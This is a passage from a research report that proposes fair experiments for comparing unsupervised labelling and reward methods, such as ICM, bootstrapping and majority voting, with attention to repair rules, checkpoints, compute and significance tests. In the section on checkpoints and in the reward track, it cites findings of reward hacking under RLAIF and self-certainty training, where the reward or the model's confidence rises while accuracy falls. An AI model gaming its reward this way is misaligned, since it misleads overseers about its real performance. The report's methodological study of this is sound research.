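Labels can also influence the choice of training settings, which is easier to overlook. Wen and colleagues lowered ICM's weight on predictability according to how quickly the search moved, which needs no labels, but choosing a learning rate by benchmark accuracy does require them. One workable compromise is to tune every method on a single labelled benchmark, with the same number of trials each, and then compare the methods on other benchmarks with those settings fixed. This still uses labels, but not those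 of the benchmarks used for the comparison.

### One model, one prompt, one set of items

A judge stronger than the policy may add knowledge that the policy lacks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a finding that many of RLAIF's gains may come from using a much stronger model as the critic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o had a similar advantage. They sampled ten labels per example from it and used the majority label. Fine-tuning Llama on those labels still gave lower accuracy than ICM's, 75.1% against 77.0% on GSM8K and 81.9% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA. The nine-point gap on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because ICM's labels benefited from the leaky consistency rule, and Wen and colleagues do not describe repairing GPT-4o's labels. A fair comparison uses the same base model to label, judge and grade, and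 trains a copy of it.

Mahbub and colleagues split the work between a base model and a chat model. They did not include a baseline in which the chat model sees the same examples with the base model's zero-shot labels. That baseline would show how much the search improves on labels that take one pass each.

Every method should also use the same prompt, so researchers have to rerun ICM with that prompt instead of copying its published scores. In the closest comparison so far, a trailing space in the prompt meant that ICM and the other methods were tested under unequal conditions. Researchers can catch this kind of fault without labels by adding up the probability the model gives to the two label words. If most of the probability goes to other tokens, as it did when Llama continued the faulty prompts with numbers, the prompt needs fixing.

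Every method should also use the same unlabelled items. A self-rewarding loop that invents its own prompts trains on different data from ICM, so a difference in results could come from the data rather than the method. In the GSM8K data that Shrivastava and colleagues used, each test question has exactly one right and one wrong solution. A method that sees both solutions together can exploit this guarantee, which real tasks rarely offer, so every method should judge test solutions one at a time.

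### Repair for every method or for none

Fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels, without any search, nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels for two datasets. If only ICM's labels had been repaired, the gain from repair would have looked like a gain from search. Testing each label source with and without repair separates the two effects.

Comparing only each method's best run may hide the effect of repair. Wen and colleagues observe that removing the consistency rules often leaves ICM's maximal performance unchanged but increases the variance, because the search more often ends with the same label on every example.

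ICM's search repairs contradictions using its own score, while the scalable variant and the simple methods use the model's confidence. If the repair technique differed between methods, the comparison could not separate its effect from that of the label source. The simplest solution is to apply confidence-based repair to every method's finished labels, while also keeping ICM's internal repair because it is part of the published algorithm.

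The rules for GSM8K and Alpaca come from the statements themselves. TruthfulQA has no equally simple rule that avoids using the golden labels, so the fair choice is to turn repair off for all methods on that dataset.

### The last checkpoint and every run

Shrivastava and colleagues argued that it is unfair to report only the peak accuracy of their ICM run on Alpaca, because an unsupervised method cannot assume a validation set good enough to find the peak. Accuracy later fell by about 29 points, so the choice of checkpoint greatly affects the reported result.

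Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In the RLAIF baseline of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the final answers and the judge's agreement with the true labels fell. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report that continued training on average self-certainty, Intuitor's reward, can raise confidence and lower accuracy. They propose rewarding a response only when comparing its confidence with that of other responses over several stretches of text gives enough support. They report that accuracy then holds up better as training continues, an advantage that a table of peak scores would not show.

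Researchers should therefore fix the number of training steps in advance and report accuracy at the last one. They can still plot accuracy throughout the run, since using golden labels for evaluation is acceptable. They should also test more than one training length, because for two models, majority voting's gap behind Co-RL was several times larger at the end of training than in the main results. A short run and one several times longer would show both the early gain and any later collapse.

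Averages can also hide a collapse. If nine runs end at 77% and one at 50%, the mean is 74.3%, which looks like the result of a slightly weaker but dependable method. Someone who plans to use the method without labels needs to know that one run in ten failed and that the training signal might not have revealed it. The results section should list every run and count collapses by a definition fixed in advance, such as a final accuracy at least ten points below the starting model's.

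Picking a run by the method's own score is legitimate. Mahbub and colleagues restarted ICM from several random seeds and kept the labels with the highest coherence score, which requires no golden labels. The comparison should still count the compute used by the discarded runs and give the other methods the same opportunity to restart.

### A proposed experiment on label sources

The experiment below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. Its first track tests where labels should come from, using the base model Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Alpaca.

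| Label source | Repair off | Repair on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot verdict | the model's label for each statement | the most confident label settles each linked group |
| Bootstrapping | two rounds, zero-shot and then with eight examples | the same, with repair after each round |
| Confidence filter | the most confident half of the zero-shot labels | repair, then keep the most confident half |
| ICM | search on mutual predictability alone | the published search, then the common repair |

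The procedure is:

1. Draw 2,048 unlabelled statements, keeping linked statements together.
2. Label them in each of the eight ways, with five random seeds. ICM works in batches of 256 to limit its cost.
3. Record how many labels match the golden labels, for evaluation only.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each label set.
5. Test each model on new statements, one at a time and without repair.

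This comes to 80 fine-tuning runs. They could all use Wen and colleagues' recipe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which updates every parameter over three passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The filter's runs would need six passes instead, because the filter supplies only half as many examples and all runs should get the same number of updates. Otherwise the comparison would mix up the effect of better labels with the effect of less training.

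Fixed labels put the simple methods at some disadvantage, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that relabelling with the updated model helped on small training sets. Extra runs should start with labels from each source and, as they did, relabel the next 512 statements after each round of training. If ICM leads with fixed labels but not with relabelling, its search mainly provides a better starting point, and a few rounds of self-training can make up for skipping it.

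Researchers can also calculate ICM's score for labels that ICM did not produce. They should do so for every complete label set in the experiment, and then compare the scores with label accuracy:

- If ICM's labels score higher than bootstrapped ones but are no more accurate, the search works and the objective is a poor guide to the truth.
- If bootstrapped labels score as high as ICM's, the search adds nothing that simple prompting lacks.
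- If higher scores go with higher accuracy across all the sets, mutual predictability is a useful signal, however one obtains the labels.

No published result separates these cases. The filter's labels cover only part of the data, so its scores would not be comparable.

### What the search costs

To label 256 statements, ICM needs at least 32,896 forward passes, while two rounds of bootstrapping need 512. That makes ICM 64 times as expensive if every pass costs the same, but the prompts differ greatly in length. When ICM has $k$ labelled examples, each of its $k$ passes reads all $k$ of them, so the total number of examples read is

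$$\sum_{k=1}^{256} k^2 = \frac{256 \cdot 257 \cdot 513}{6} = 5{,}625{,}216$$

| Way of labelling 256 statements | Forward passes | Examples read |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, one search step per label | 32,896 | 5,625,216 |
| Bootstrapping, 8 examples in the second round | 512 | 2,560 |
| Bootstrapping, 128 examples in the second round | 512 | 33,280 |

By this count, ICM reads about 170 times as much text as bootstrapping with long prompts and about 2,200 times as much as bootstrapping with short ones. Reusing computation for identical prompt beginnings would roughly halve ICM's figure, and would help bootstrapping far more if every statement shared the same examples. However, the table understates ICM's figure because it allows for only one search step per label, and the search takes two to four in practice. The fairest measure is chip-hours on the same hardware, reported alongside passes and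 tokens.

Because ICM uses so much compute for search, one baseline should also search. Researchers could run bootstrapping ten times with different random examples, calculate each label set's mutual predictability, and keep the set that scores highest. The runs take 5,120 passes and the scoring takes 2,560. The total of 7,680 is less than a quarter of ICM's minimum. If this baseline matches ICM, simulated annealing is unnecessary, even if the objective is sound.

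### Controls for the labels

The equal-accuracy control by Mahbub and colleagues is a good template, but it does not show whether ICM's labels beat equally accurate labels from a method that needs less compute. To test this, researchers could collect many bootstrapped label sets and use golden labels to pick ones within half a point of ICM's accuracy. The golden labels would be used only for this after-the-fact diagnosis, so they would not help any method learn.

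Random errors also need to respect the consistency rules. Flipping the label of "reply A is better" but not "reply B is better" creates a contradiction as well as an error, so with repair on, the control should flip both labels together.

Golden labels provide the ceiling, which is measured with both about 2,000 and about 30,000 examples because it rises with more data. ICM in batches of 256 would need about 3.9 million passes to label 30,000 examples, so the larger run may be practical only with the scalable variant. That variant deserves a separate row because it is closer to self-training.

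The floor should include a prompt with randomly labelled examples and a fine-tuning run on random labels. A second model family would also help, preferably one with public pretraining data, such as OLMo, so that anyone can check the data for benchmark questions. Wen and colleagues could not do this for Llama.

### A second track for rewards

The second track uses the same base model and reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in every run and changes only the reward. It trains on maths questions with numerical answers, which suit majority voting.

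- **Same-model judge.** A frozen copy of the base model reads each solution, and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" to the question of whether the answer is correct.
- **Majority vote.** The reward is 1 for a solution that reaches the group's most common answer and 0 for the others.
- **ICM reward model.** ICM labels solutions written by the base model, a copy of that model learns to predict the labels, and its truth score becomes the reward.

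Alizadeh and colleagues provide a precedent for the ICM reward model. They labelled 4,000 moral comparisons with ICM, trained a Mistral-based reward model on them, and used it to label the remaining data for a final reward model. The final model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels, and they then trained a policy with each. They did not compare ICM with other self-generated labels, so the proposed track also needs a reward model trained in the same way on bootstrapped labels. Without it, nobody could tell whether an advantage over the plain judge came from ICM's labels or from fine-tuning a judge on any labels.

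A fair comparison includes two control runs, one trained with true answers as the ceiling and one trained with random rewards as the floor. The random-reward control matters most for Qwen models, because their maths scores can rise even when the reward carries no information. Llama is therefore the better model for the main runs, and Qwen can show how much the results depend on the model family.

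The evaluator has to be independent of all the rewards. For maths, a program can check final answers against the reference answers. For open-ended replies, voting can't be used, and blinded human comparisons, with response lengths reported, are the safest choice. A model can evaluate ordinary text adequately. For example, the model that scored open-ended answers for Mahbub and colleagues had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. But reinforcement learning changes the text that a model writes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge agreed less with the true labels as the policy learned, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards.

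Researchers should score the reward models separately from the policies. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studied reward models for images and text built without human preference labels. It found that a reward model's rank on benchmarks did not predict its rank in best-of-N selection, which means generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. A reward model that labels fixed pairs well may still pick poor outputs from a new policy. If ICM's reward model won on label accuracy but lost on policy accuracy, reporting only label accuracy would lead readers to choose the method with the less accurate policy.

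### How large a test can settle the question

ICM's lead on Alpaca was 68.0% to 65.5%, on 933 test comparisons. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, which is the typical size of the error from the luck of which items are in the test, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{933}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points, and the figure for 65.5% is about 1.6. If each model had answered a different set of 933 items, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 2.5 points or more, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. Wen and colleagues report a spread of 0.7 and 0.6 points over three runs, but that measures the variation between training runs scored on the same test items. It does not include the luck of which items are in the test.

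A paired test is more sensitive because it uses the fact that both models answered the same items. Items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only the first model is right on $b$ items and only the second on $c$, McNemar's test calculates

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value beyond about 1.96 in either direction would come up by chance less than 5% of the time. ICM's lead is about 23 items, so $b - c = 23$. Whether it counts as significant depends on how often the two models differ:

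| Items on which the models differ | Only ICM-trained model right | Only human-label model right | $z$ | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 61 | 38 | 2.31 | 2% |
| 199 | 111 | 88 | 1.63 | 10% |
| 299 | 161 | 138 | 1.33 | 18% |

The lead is significant at the 5% level only if the models differ on 137 items or fewer. Wen and colleagues report the accuracies but not how many items the models differ on, so readers cannot run this test. Publishing each model's answer to every test item would make the test possible.

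The difference between ICM and bootstrapping may be smaller still, since *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that both optimize nearly the same objective under certain conditions. If two models differ on 20% of items, a test needs about 2,500 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2.5-point gap. Each Alpaca test label comes from four annotators, so a larger test would cost money, though the new labels would be used only for evaluation. On GSM8K, solutions to the same question are related, so the analysis should resample whole questions instead of treating each solution as independent.

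Eight cells allow 28 pairwise comparisons. Even if all eight methods were equally good, an average of 1.4 comparisons would pass the 5% significance threshold. The researchers should therefore name the main comparison before they begin. The obvious choice is ICM against bootstrapping, both with repair.

### Data on which the methods should fail

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing on data that contain the difficulties of the intended application, and their own datasets can be used for this. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM and did not fine-tune, so both tracks would add new evidence. Some cells need changes. For example, on the dataset where 99% of shell commands are safe, the filter should keep the most confident labels overall, because keeping an equal number from each class would use information that no real user has.

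As another remedy for rare classes, Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the data roughly with a zero-shot prompt and resampling it until the classes look balanced. This needs no human labels, and every method could use it. They warn that it could fail if the rough labels follow a misleading feature instead of the truth.

Researchers can test ICM's objective directly on the problems with a professor's endorsement before running the search. They can score two complete label sets, one that follows the professor and one that follows the correct arithmetic, which takes 512 passes for 256 statements. If the professor's labels score higher, a better search would make ICM worse on these data. If the correct labels score higher and ICM still fails, the search is the cause, and more restarts or a slower cooling schedule might help.

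A method can also improve on a stress test because its designers have fitted it to that test. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried about a "minimum viable fix" that solves the latest benchmark by adding training data about the flaw it measures. In reply, the team set a higher bar of solving most of the problem on several realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people. For the proposed experiment, a separate group could build one dataset with a misleading feature of its own choosing and release it only after the prompts, settings and run lengths are final.
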